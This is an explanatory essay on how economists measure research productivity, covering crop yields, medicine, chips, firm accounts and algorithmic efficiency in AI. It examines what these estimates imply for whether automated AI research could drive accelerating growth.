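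Pests and weeds make research look less productive than it is. They evolve resistance to the chemicals farmers use, so yields would fall if researchers stopped developing new chemicals. Guzey and colleagues imagine that each herbicide works for ten years and that researchers invent a new one every ten years. In this example, yields never rise even though the researchers are as productive as ever.

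If resistance would otherwise reduce yields by 1 percent a year and yields actually grow by 1.5 percent, research contributes 2.5 percent. Counting that full contribution would raise the r for corn from 0.22 to about 0.37. These numbers are illustrative, since Guzey and colleagues don't estimate how much resistance reduces yields. Whether to make this correction is also debatable. Someone who wants to know how much research it takes to raise yields should include the work of replacing old herbicides, because farmers can't do without it.

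### Smoking, screening and who gets the disease

Deaths from heart disease fall when fewer people smoke or when more people can see a doctor, even if doctors have learned nothing new. Medical research helped show that smoking was dangerous, but a person who quits today may be responding to a discovery from decades ago, or to a higher tobacco tax. The heart disease estimate attributes all of these gains to research done around the time when deaths fell.

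The cancer estimate has a different problem because it uses five-year survival after diagnosis, which screening can raise without extending anyone's life. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70. If doctors diagnose him at 67, he counts as a death within five years. If screening finds the same cancer at 64, he counts as a survivor, but he still dies at 70. Screening can also find tumours that would never have caused harm. If 50 of 100 patients survive for five years and screening adds 50 harmless cases, the survival rate rises from 50 to 67 percent, but the number of deaths stays the same.

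Guzey and colleagues found a comment in Bloom and colleagues' program code that explains why they used survival after diagnosis for cancer but not for heart disease. Bloom and colleagues first used ordinary death rates for breast cancer and found that deaths had risen between 1975 and the early 1990s, as they had for all cancers. They concluded that people were surviving other diseases and living long enough to get cancer, so they switched measures for cancer.

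Guzey and colleagues suspect that Bloom and colleagues chose the measures that gave the nicest results. The reason given in the comment is sensible, since success against heart disease shouldn't make cancer research look worse. But comparing death rates among people of the same age would have avoided much of that problem without ignoring prevention.

The formula for years of life saved also depends on how common a disease is. If cancer's share of deaths rises from 20 to 25 percent and everything else stays the same, a 2 percent fall in cancer mortality saves 25 percent more years than before. This is a reasonable way to measure the benefit to the population, but it makes cancer researchers look more productive merely because more people are dying of cancer.

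### Could the chip result disappear?

Guzey and colleagues also question the 18-fold rise in chip research. They start with the 8-fold rise that Bloom and colleagues found when they counted only semiconductor research. They then suppose that half of this research now goes into other products, such as sensors and solar cells, which leaves a 4-fold rise. If the average researcher is also only a quarter as productive because the best people have moved into software, effective research effort hasn't risen at all. Finally, they suppose that ageing, bureaucratic companies make it twice as hard to turn ideas into products, which would mean that ideas for better chips have become twice as easy to find.

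Apart from the 8-fold figure, these adjustments are guesses. The talent adjustment relies on studies of mathematically gifted young people, which are weak evidence about the average engineer at a chip company. Guzey and colleagues don't believe the final result themselves and consider it extremely unlikely that the required research effort stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues make the same point in their reply, asking whether anyone really believes that the number of researchers working on Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 and 2005. The reply doesn't address the evidence on TFP.

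Adjusting for talent and for other products raises r, which strengthens the usual conclusion about chips. If effort rose only 4-fold over 43 years, it grew by about 3.2 percent a year, and r would be about 11 instead of 5. If bureaucracy made companies worse at using ideas, however, β measures that decline as well as the difficulty of the research. It would then be a poor guide to research in younger companies or by AI systems.

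Guzey and colleagues are also sceptical that pay reflects talent. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, was the best-paid researcher at his semiconductor laboratory in 1956, but he earned only five times as much as the worst-paid. If a company lost ten brilliant researchers and needed 1,000 ordinary ones, each on a fifth of the pay, to replace them, its spending would rise 20-fold. Its research effort would appear to rise by the same factor, even though the new team achieved no more than the old one.

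### Algorithmic efficiency as a residual

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually measure how much AI capability has improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from more training compute, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the way economists calculate TFP. The simplest version assumes that capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

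C = A · T, so A = C / T

Suppose a new model uses 4 times as much compute as an old one but performs as well as the old method would have with 12 times the old model's compute. The remaining factor of 3 is attributed to algorithms.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to look for this progress in data on individual models. One is to find a newer model that performs as well as an older one but used less training compute, and the other is to compare models that used similar amounts of compute at different times. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Algorithms didn't become five times as efficient in a month, so the gap between a single pair of models reflects differences between the companies more than the pace of research.

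Any error in measuring compute carries over into the residual. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of training compute are uncertain for models released since 2024. If the new model in the example had used 8 times as much compute as the old one instead of 4, algorithms would have improved only 1.5-fold. If that improvement took a year and research effort tripled over the same year, r would be 0.37 instead of 1. An error that changed every model's compute estimate by the same proportion would cancel out, because r depends only on growth.

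The residual also includes gains from compute that T leaves out. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they cost much more to run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to such models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. If we count that whole gain as efficiency, we leave out the extra compute needed to run the models.

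### Innovations that pay off at large scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms for language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this improvement came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same level of performance. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than half.

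Multiplying the separate gains suggested that a modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language model before 2017. When Gundlach and colleagues tested all the changes together, the model was only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, including better data, brought the total gain to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

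They found a likely explanation when they trained models of different sizes. The Transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM and underlies today's language models, gained a larger advantage as compute increased. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low standard of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the trend gives an advantage of about 77 times at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. At 2023 amounts, even an early version of the Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

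Developers also learned to divide compute better between making a model larger and training it on more data. By 2023 this had contributed another factor of 3.7. These two innovations and the smaller changes bring the total to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two innovations account for 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

The results from small models are solid evidence that the advantage of Transformers grows with scale. The exact multiples at 2023 scale are much less certain, because the models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and the projections cover roughly a millionfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to how LSTMs improve with scale, and that better settings could make large LSTMs more efficient. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before much of the recent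 progress from reinforcement learning.

Scale dependence means that measured efficiency can grow without new research. By these projections, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew at least 4.6-fold between 2017 and 2023, or about 29 percent a year, just because developers used more compute. The same problem arises with corn, where new seed is worth more in densely planted fields.

The choice of comparison model matters for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models that use the same modern algorithm but ever more compute. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. If research effort triples each year, r is 0.44 when the baseline is LSTMs and zero when it is the Transformer.

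The earlier r values of 0.37 for small models and 0.83 for the largest are based on Cunningham and colleagues' summary of this evidence.

The lower figure isn't necessarily the right one, even if companies can't get more chips. A company whose compute stopped growing today would still have a lot of it, and could benefit fully from any new algorithm that works well at that scale. By the projections from Gundlach and colleagues, someone who already had 2023 amounts of compute in 2012 would have received the full 3,360-fold gain from the discoveries of the next eleven years. But the advantage of the algorithms the company already uses would stop growing. The company might also miss some discoveries, because an innovation that helps only at a larger scale can look unimpressive in the experiments it has enough compute to run.

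### When better algorithms stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how badly the residual can mislead. Suppose that capability is:

C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, because beyond that point there isn't enough compute for further improvements to help.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability (C) | Measured efficiency (C / T) |
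|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 40,000 | 200 |

Raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it further to 1,000 has no additional effect. When compute then doubles, capability quadruples and measured efficiency doubles, although the algorithms haven't changed.

As long as A is above T, measured efficiency equals T. If training compute quadrupled each year and research effort tripled, the usual method would give an r of ln 4 / ln 3, about 1.26, even if researchers discovered nothing. Someone using that estimate could predict that automated research would accelerate progress on a fixed stock of chips, when capability would stay at T². This is an extreme form of the bias from growing compute that Chan and colleagues warn about.

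Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason for optimism about progress with fixed compute. Companies kept buying more chips, so researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale. They had little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed supply of chips, and a company with a fixed supply couldn't have tested algorithms that needed far more compute than it had. If chips became scarce, researchers could focus on getting more out of the compute they had, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

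Some evidence suggests that progress at a modest scale can be fast. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. That is about 2.5-fold a year, which would give an r of 0.85 if research effort tripled each year. This doesn't directly contradict the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found, because their models were smaller than GPT-2 and their data end earlier. Matching GPT-2 is also much easier than improving on today's best models with a fixed amount of compute.

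Forecasts of a self-sustaining acceleration depend heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli estimates the returns to research for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. About half of his simulations lead to such an acceleration. The share is 85 percent in the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and zero in the fifth with the slowest. Knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

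### Progress from better data

Better training data also raises capability without raising training compute, so measures of algorithmic efficiency include its effect. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", a claim that Cunningham and colleagues list among the best evidence against acceleration. Data progress here includes both filtering pretraining text and buying or creating data for later training.

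The available evidence doesn't support the claim that better data accounts for most of the efficiency gains in initial training up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets in which the best new one was supposedly ten times as efficient as earlier ones, but most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold gain is about 11 percent of the estimated 22,000-fold improvement, and even a tenfold gain is only 23 percent. However, Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data themselves, and they note that newer datasets could matter more. The comparison also doesn't cover the later stages of training, where companies now spend heavily on data.

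A gain from filtering may happen only once. Suppose that total training efficiency tripled each year for five years, and that better filtering contributed a tenfold gain over that period. Once the gain from filtering ended, efficiency would grow only about 1.9-fold a year. With research effort still tripling each year, the measured r would drop from 1 to 0.58, even if other research went as well as before.

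Data that a company buys is more like compute than like a new idea. If purchased data accounted for a third of efficiency growth, subtracting it would reduce an r of 1 to 0.67. Alternatively, we can treat data as a research input. If data made up a fifth of research spending and grew fivefold a year, while staff and compute tripled, the same r of 1 would fall to about 0.91. This higher figure applies when the supply of data grows along with everything else.

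The right correction for a forecast depends on whether AI systems can produce the data themselves. Cunningham and colleagues think data for later training may be easier to expand and automate than better filtering, and that AI systems could help design the environments in which future models practise. If they can, some of the progress from data belongs in the feedback loop, and subtracting all of it would make r too low. The answer may also vary by subject. Chan and colleagues point out that models can quickly generate and check their own attempts in mathematics and programming, whereas progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

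## Which researchers to count, and knowledge from outside

AI researchers rely on ideas from mathematicians, chip designers, programmers of free software and people at rival companies. Calculating r requires deciding which of these people count towards research effort. Economists call any contribution to progress from those left out a knowledge spillover.

Bloom and colleagues included equipment makers in the semiconductor study, so a better machine for printing circuits was a result of the research they counted. If they had counted only chipmakers, the same machine would have been a spillover. In agriculture, counting the world's research instead of only America's lowered the estimate of r from about 0.6 to 0.4.

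Counting every researcher in the world would leave nobody out, but most of them have no effect on chips. If their number doubles, we learn nothing about how hard chips are to improve.

### When outside knowledge can explain a fall

A discovery in another branch of materials science might lead to a better computer chip. As Bloom and colleagues argue, such discoveries make chip research look more productive, so they can't explain why research productivity fell.

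This is right if the help is steady or growing. If outsiders always supplied 20 of the 35 percentage points by which transistor counts grew each year, chip researchers always supplied the other 15. Doing so took them 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, so their own research productivity also fell 18-fold. But if the outside contribution shrank from 20 points in 1971 to 5 in 2014, the chip researchers' contribution doubled from 15 points to 30, and their research productivity fell only 9-fold.

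Bloom and colleagues mention this exception in a footnote and say they know of no evidence for it. For research productivity to have stayed constant, outsiders would have had to supply at least 94 percent of the progress in 1971 and none in 2014. A smaller decline in spillovers could still distort an estimate of r.

### Measuring spillovers between firms

The standard method for measuring research spillovers between companies comes from *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013). One company's research can help another by giving it ideas, but it can also hurt it by taking its customers. If an economist looks only at the total effect on sales or profits, the two effects can partly cancel out and make spillovers look small.

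To separate them, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen place each company in a "technology space", according to the kinds of patents it holds, and in a "product market space", according to what it sells. A common measure of how close two companies are in technology space is:

closeness = (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …) / √[(p₁² + p₂² + …) × (q₁² + q₂² + …)]

Here p₁ is the share of one company's patents in the first field, q₁ is the other company's share in the same field, and so on. Closeness is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the companies have no fields in common.

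For example, suppose company X has 80 percent of its patents in chips and 20 percent in software. Company Y has the reverse, and company Z has only chip patents. X's closeness is 0.47 to Y and 0.97 to Z. If Y and Z have each invested $100 million in research, the outside research relevant to X totals $47 million + $97 million = $144 million. The same calculation with sales instead of patents measures how much research X's competitors are doing. An economist can then estimate how X's performance responds to its own research, to the outside pool of knowledge and to its competitors' research.

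This measure treats chips and software as unrelated fields, although an advance in one may help the other. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen therefore also use a "Mahalanobis" measure, which allows for links between fields.

A scientific breakthrough could lead X and its neighbouring companies to do more research and make them all more successful, so a correlation between the neighbours' research and X's success wouldn't prove that knowledge had spread. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen deal with this by using changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some American companies than for others. If X does better after a tax change leads its neighbours to do more research, a shared breakthrough is a less likely explanation.

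They find that the knowledge effect is larger than the loss of customers. The gross social return to research, which includes the gains to other companies, is at least twice the private return to the company that pays for it. Smaller companies generate lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches, where fewer other companies can use their discoveries.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, applied the method to about three decades of American data. Spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, and the social return was about four times the private return. In an earlier version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, they reported that this ratio had risen from three to four and that spillovers seemed to increase during the boom of 1995 to 2004. These results support Bloom and colleagues' view that shrinking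 spillovers don't explain falling research productivity. But the evidence is for companies in general, and it doesn't cover the 1970s, when the chip data begin.

Over a longer period, spillovers may have weakened. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, used language models to compare the text of more than 11 million American patents from 1836 to 2023. Inventions became less and less similar, and cases of separate inventors claiming the same invention at about the same time became 98 percent less common. In their model, inventors move apart to claim new territory, which makes each invention more valuable but harder for others to absorb. They attribute about 40 percent of the long-run fall in American research productivity to this process.

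The 40 percent figure depends on their model, and they warn that different ways of representing patent text can lead to opposite conclusions about whether inventions are moving apart. If the figure also applied to the decline that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy since the 1930s, the remaining causes would give a β of about 2.0 instead of 3.4, and an r of 0.49 instead of 0.29. The r of 0.49 would apply if inventors stopped moving apart, but 0.29 is still the better guide if they continue.

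### One company's return and the field's return

The ratio of social to private returns compares amounts of money, whereas r compares percentages, so multiplying one company's estimated r by two or four doesn't give the r for its field. Private returns also include earnings from customers taken from rivals. An AI company could earn a lot by matching a competitor's product and winning half of its users, without adding anything to the field's knowledge.

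Even when money and rivalry are ignored, a company's return on research differs from the field's. Suppose that ten AI labs of equal size share every discovery at once, and that r is 1 for all of them together. If one lab increases its research by 10 percent, the total rises by 1 percent, and every lab's algorithms eventually become 1 percent more efficient, so the lab's return on its own research is 0.1. An economist who compared the ten labs would find no link between research and efficiency, because the lab that did more research would have algorithms no more efficient than the others'.

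If the labs shared nothing, each lab's return on its own research would be the full r of 1. So a single company can have a low return while the field has a high one, and inferring one from the other requires knowing how much the companies learn from each other.

### Where to draw the boundary for AI

The narrowest count covers one lab. Wider counts cover all the leading companies or everyone who writes machine-learning papers, and the widest adds chip designers, mathematicians and open-source programmers. The available growth rates for these groups cover different periods, and several are old. The last column below is based on the assumptions that efficiency triples each year and that each group did all the research itself. It leaves out compute so that only the choice of researchers varies.

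| People counted | Annual growth | Period | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | 2.3-fold | After November 2022 | 1.3 |
| Staff of leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold | Mostly before 2025 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Authors of deep-learning papers on computer vision | About 1.9-fold | 2012–2022 | 1.7 |
| Authors of papers on SAT solvers | 9 percent | 1997–2018 | 13 |
| Semiconductor researchers | 7 percent | 1971–2014 | 16 |

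The last two values are absurd as estimates for AI, because neither group built today's language models. SAT solvers are only a stand-in for mathematical computer science, and the growth of open-source work is harder to measure because many contributors are part-time. But the low growth rates show why it matters how much AI progress has depended on slower-growing fields.

Suppose that research effort combines the labs' work L with outside work F, and that the labs' work has a weight of q:

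g_S = q · g_L + (1 − q) · g_F

The correct r is g_A divided by this average. Counting only the labs gives g_A / g_L instead, so the ratio of the two is:

r (labs only) / r (both) = q + (1 − q) · g_F / g_L

If the outsiders contribute anything, the ratio is 1 only when both groups grow at the same rate. If the outsiders grow more slowly, counting only the labs makes the estimate of r too low, and the error increases with the outsiders' contribution.

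Suppose that the labs grow 2.5-fold a year, the wider field grows by 20 percent, each supplies half the ideas, and efficiency triples. Counting only the labs gives:

r = ln 3 / ln 2.5 = 1.10 / 0.92 ≈ 1.2

Counting both gives:

r = ln 3 / (½ × ln 2.5 + ½ × ln 1.2) = 1.10 / 0.55 ≈ 2.0

An r of 2 is the return when the labs and the wider field both grow. If AI systems take over research only inside the labs, the relevant figure is the labs' half of that, 1.0, so the labs are no closer to a self-sustaining acceleration than the first estimate suggests. The labs-only estimate of 1.2 is too low for the whole field but too high for the labs' own research. In this formula, whenever the outside field is growing, counting only the labs overstates the return they would get without that growth.

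The error can also change the forecast in the other direction. For example, a lab might grow by 50 percent a year and supply a tenth of the ideas it uses, while the rest of the field grows 2.5-fold and efficiency doubles. Counting only that lab gives an r of 1.7, but counting everyone gives 0.8, which is below the simple threshold for acceleration even if the whole field automates its research.

These examples keep the weights fixed even though one group grows much faster, which might be right if labs always need some outside ideas. If labs can replace outside ideas with their own, their share rises. In the first example, if the two groups' ideas are added together and start from equal shares, total effort grows about 50-fold in five years, or 2.2-fold a year. The average r over those years would then be 1.4 instead of 2.0, and by the end the labs would supply about 98 percent of the ideas.

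Counting researchers is no way to tell which of these cases holds, but knowing where the labs' useful ideas came from would help. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to report the share of technical advances that AI systems produce. If companies also reported the share that began outside the company, that would give a rough value for 1 − q. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring standard reports on AI research, because the information companies now volunteer is incomplete and uneven.

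### From one sector to a network

Drawing a boundary around a field attributes all of its progress to its own research and treats everything else as background. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models a network of research sectors, where progress and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. Higher economic output can also fund more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

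An invented two-sector example shows how this can change the answer. Each number below is a sector's r multiplied by the percentage rise in its research effort that follows from a 1 percent advance in that sector or the other one.

| After a 1 percent advance in | Software eventually gains | Chips eventually gain |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Chips | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Software alone falls short of the threshold of 1, since each 1 percent advance brings only another 0.8 percent. Chips alone fall further short, at 0.3 percent. But a 1 percent advance in software also improves chips by 0.4 percent. Better chips then help chip research, and these repeated gains raise the total improvement in chips to 0.4 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.57 percent. Each 1 percent improvement in chips improves software by 0.4 percent, so software gains another 0.4 × 0.57, or about 0.23 percent. Adding the direct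 effect of 0.8 percent gives 1.03 percent, just above the threshold.

Together, the two sectors can therefore sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. If software improved chips by 0.3 percent instead of 0.4, the total would be 0.97 and growth would slow. The result depends on the links between sectors, which a study of software alone doesn't estimate.

Crossing the threshold also doesn't guarantee fast acceleration. Chan and colleagues point out that companies can use better software in their research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A feedback loop that depends on chip production could therefore take much longer than one that involves only software.

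Money can strengthen the loop as well. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, higher output can pay for more compute and data, and the strengths of separate loops add up. They roughly calibrate the software loop at 0.56. With r at 1, an economic loop would have to supply the other 0.44 to reach the threshold, which means a 1 percent gain in efficiency would need to attract enough revenue or investment to raise research effort by 0.44 percent.

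A model with four sectors needs four values of r and up to sixteen estimates of how research effort in each sector responds to progress in every sector, including itself. Modeling the economic loop also requires estimates of how much each technology raises output and how much of the extra output goes into research. Studies of spillovers between firms estimate an average effect across many kinds of company, so they can't show, for example, how much improvements in software help people design chips.

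In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research, combined with 5 percent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity (infinite growth in finite time) within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. The simulation is a good reason not to dismiss small amounts of automation outside software, but the six-year figure deserves little weight until someone measures the links between sectors. Chan and colleagues add that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would hold research back.

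### Copying and secrecy

AI companies learn from one another's papers and released models, and from employees who change jobs. This makes a company that is catching up a poor source for an estimate of r. Suppose that efficiency at the leading companies triples each year, and that a company starts out a tenth as efficient and catches up in two years. Its efficiency rises 90-fold, or about 9.5-fold a year. If its research effort tripled each year, its r would appear to be about 2, although the leaders' r with the same growth in effort is only 1. (Studying only companies that succeeded creates a separate bias.)

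Growing secrecy would create the shrinking spillover that Bloom and colleagues describe in their footnote. Suppose five equal labs each triple their research every year. At first they share everything, so each can use the work of all five. Four years later they share nothing. Each lab's own effort has grown 81-fold, but the research it can use has grown only 16-fold, from 5 units to 81, or about twofold a year. If efficiency also tripled every year, the usual calculation would give an r of 1, while the correct figure would be about 1.6.

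The real loss would be smaller if the labs had already been duplicating much of one another's work, or if they could still learn from their rivals' papers and former employees. But secrecy might also keep labs from noticing the duplication, and more of them would then use compute on ideas that another lab had already tried.

Author counts err in the opposite direction, because they miss researchers whose employers stop publishing. An economist can therefore overestimate r by counting authors and underestimate it by counting lab employees over the same years. Agreement between the two methods would be more reassuring if the labs had shared their results to the same extent throughout that period.

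## Estimates from individual firms

Bloom and colleagues also studied companies listed on American stock exchanges, because chips, crops and medicine may not be typical of the whole economy. Company data also help test the argument that research spreads across a growing number of products. If the number of chipmakers grew as fast as the number of chip researchers, research productivity could be constant inside each company while it fell for the industry.

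### Measuring progress from company accounts

The data come from Compustat, a database of company accounts, which contains no direct measure of technology. Bloom and colleagues use sales, market value, employment and sales per worker instead. They measure output as the average annual growth of one of these over a decade, and effort as the company's R&D spending divided by graduate income. They leave out the two years of the financial crisis, so their decades are the 1980s, the 1990s, 2000–2007 and 2010–2015.

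Bloom and colleagues have some evidence that these measures reflect ideas. A company's market value tends to jump on news that it has won a patent, and companies with more patents later grow faster in sales and employment. Bloom and colleagues rely more on sales and employment because, in many economic models, better technology makes a company larger but doesn't raise its sales per worker.

The table gives their main results. Dividing the fall in research productivity by the rise in effort gives the slowdown in output growth.

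| Output | Decades | Companies | Rise in effort | Slowdown in output growth | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 2 | 1,712 | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Sales | 3 | 469 | 3.8-fold | 2.4-fold | 9.2-fold |
| Sales | 4 | 149 | 13.7-fold | 2.9-fold | 40.3-fold |
| Market value | 3 | 335 | 3.1-fold | 2.0-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Employment | 3 | 319 | 4.0-fold | 4.6-fold | 18.2-fold |
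| Sales per worker | 3 | 337 | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold |

These figures come from the 2017 working paper. The 2019 appendix to the published article gives the same selection rules and three- and four-decade sales samples.

Companies varied widely around these averages. Research productivity rose at 22 percent of the companies in the two-decade sales sample and 12 percent of those in the three-decade sample. It stayed roughly constant, changing by less than 1 percent a year, at fewer than 5 percent of companies in either sample.

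### How companies get into the sample

Bloom and colleagues started with 15,128 companies that had reported some R&D since 1980. The three-decade sales sample contains about 3 percent of them and the four-decade sample about 1 percent.

Including only companies that report R&D skews the sample towards large manufacturers. Measured research effort can also rise when a company starts to label existing engineering work as research, which would create a false decline in research productivity. Companies that stop doing research drop out of the sample, so those that remain are more likely to have increased it. On the other hand, if research became less productive mainly in industries that report little R&D, the sample would miss that decline.

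A different problem is that companies often list on the stock market after a period of rapid growth, when investors most want their shares. Suppose a company's sales normally grow by 10 percent a year, but a lucky product raises growth to 30 percent in the decade when the company lists. If growth then returns to 10 percent and research effort stays the same, measured research productivity falls by two-thirds, even though the company's researchers are as good as before.

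Companies can also slow down as they age, even without luck. If every company doubled its research effort each decade while its sales growth halved, research productivity would fall fourfold per decade at every company, almost exactly the decline in the two-decade sample. But if a company founded in 2000 did as well in its first decade as one founded in 1980 did, research would not have become harder for new companies.

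This example still contradicts the theory that each company is a product line with constant research productivity, but it doesn't explain why productivity falls. Research could be getting harder, the market could be saturated, or the organisation could be moving more slowly. Comparing companies of the same age in different decades would separate the effect of age from the effect of time.

The effect of survival is harder to predict. Companies whose research fails badly may go bankrupt and drop out of the sample, which hides some of the decline. Larger companies buy many successful young ones, which removes some of the most productive research too. Survivors have usually grown and can afford more researchers, which may be one reason effort rose so much in the four-decade sample.

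The last rule excludes any decade in which a company's output shrank on average. Bloom and colleagues reason that innovation doesn't cause a company to shrink, and that negative research productivity makes no sense in their equation. But the rule removes steep declines in growth, such as from 8 percent to −1 percent, as well as recoveries from −1 to 8 percent. Since growth slowed on average, it probably removes more declines than recoveries.

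Tiny positive growth rates also cause problems. A fall in a company's growth from 8 percent to 0.1 percent counts as an 80-fold slowdown, while a fall from 8 percent to 2 percent counts as only a fourfold one.

### The robustness checks

Bloom and colleagues repeated the three-decade sales calculation with different rules:

| Change to the method | Companies | Rise in effort | Slowdown in sales growth | Fall in research productivity |
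|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 3.8-fold | 2.4-fold | 9.2-fold |
| Raise all growth rates below 1 percent to 1 percent | 986 | 2.3-fold | 3.4-fold | 7.9-fold |
| Also lower an equal number of the highest rates | 986 | 2.3-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.0-fold |
| Use median annual growth instead of the mean | 586 | 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Keep only companies with rising research effort | 356 | 5.1-fold | 2.3-fold | 11.6-fold |
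| Drop companies with any decade of negative growth | 367 | 5.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 17.9-fold |

The second and third rows add back companies that shrank, which more than doubles the sample. Research productivity still falls at least sixfold, so excluding those companies didn't create the decline. But rising effort causes most of the decline in the original sample, while slower sales growth accounts for more than half of it in the larger one. Ageing and the timing of stock-market listings can explain slower growth more easily than rising effort.

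A further check weights all companies equally instead of giving more weight to those with more researchers. The working paper reports results identical to the earlier ones in every digit, which would be very unlikely with different weights, so this check provides little evidence.

Every row still covers only listed companies that reported R&D and lasted for decades. The published study therefore adds government census data on about 1,300 American manufacturers, which include private companies and the American subsidiaries of foreign ones but exclude work done abroad. The OECD summarises the result as a substantial decline in research productivity for manufacturing too. But the census sample leaves out companies outside manufacturing and those that didn't survive from one decade to the next.

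Research effort in the three-decade sample rose 3.8-fold, so research productivity would have fallen 3.8-fold even if sales growth had not slowed. Selection would have to explain both why sales growth slowed and why it did not rise 3.8-fold, as constant research productivity would have required. That seems unlikely. The exact size of the decline is much less certain.

### What sales growth measures

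If a chipmaker cuts its prices by 30 percent and sells 50 percent more chips, its sales revenue rises by only 5 percent. Bloom and colleagues adjust sales for general inflation, but this doesn't correct for the falling price of chips. Revenue can also rise without a new idea. If a company buys its only rival, then raises prices by 20 percent and loses 10 percent of its customers, its revenue rises by 8 percent.

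Competition can also hide progress. If two companies share a market that grows by 5 percent a year, and both double their research, their products may improve twice as fast. But if neither wins customers from the other, their sales still grow by 5 percent and measured research productivity halves.

Sales also change the scale of r. Suppose that a company's price falls in proportion to improvements in its technology A, and that each 1 percent price cut raises the quantity sold by ε percent. The price is then proportional to 1/A and the quantity to A^ε, so:

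sales = price × quantity, which is proportional to A^(ε − 1)

If ε is 4, sales grow three times as fast as technology, so an r based on sales is three times as high as one based on technology.

The three-decade samples in the appendix by Bloom and colleagues allow a rough estimate of β and r. With a wage deflator that grows 1 percentage point a year faster than graduate income, β is 1.0 for sales (r = 1.0), 0.8 for market value (r = 1.25), 1.7 for employment (r = 0.6) and 0.8 for sales per worker (r = 1.25). Companies seem much closer to the acceleration threshold than the American economy, whose r is about 0.3. But if ε is 4, the r of 1.0 for sales becomes 0.33 for technology. Since ε varies between products, an r based on sales is weak evidence of whether technological progress could sustain itself.

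### Germany and China

Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied the same rules to companies in Germany and China. They had enough data to compare only two decades.

The German data come from an innovation survey of 64,902 companies from 1992 to 2017. Half of the companies have 31 or fewer employees, and most are private, so bias toward listed companies is not the main problem. But the sample may still be unrepresentative, because participation is voluntary and only 230 to 1,317 companies had enough data, depending on the measure of output. Research effort grew by 1.5 to 4.9 percent a year, and research productivity fell by 2.4 to 7.8 percent a year.

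One of the German measures counts only sales of new products and services. Research productivity fell by 3.7 percent a year on this measure, compared with 7.8 percent for total sales. Sales of new products are more closely connected to research, so total sales may exaggerate the decline. The evidence for this is weak because the two figures cover different groups of companies.

Boeing and Hünermund studied listed companies in China from 2001 to 2019. Research effort grew by 21 to 24 percent a year, and research productivity fell by 15 to 29 percent a year. The fall slowed to about 7 percent a year within the 2010s, so the higher figures are a poor guide to a long-run trend. The share of companies doing research rose from 40 percent in the first decade to 91 percent in the second. If some of these companies were already doing research and only began to report it, effort grew more slowly than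 the data show.

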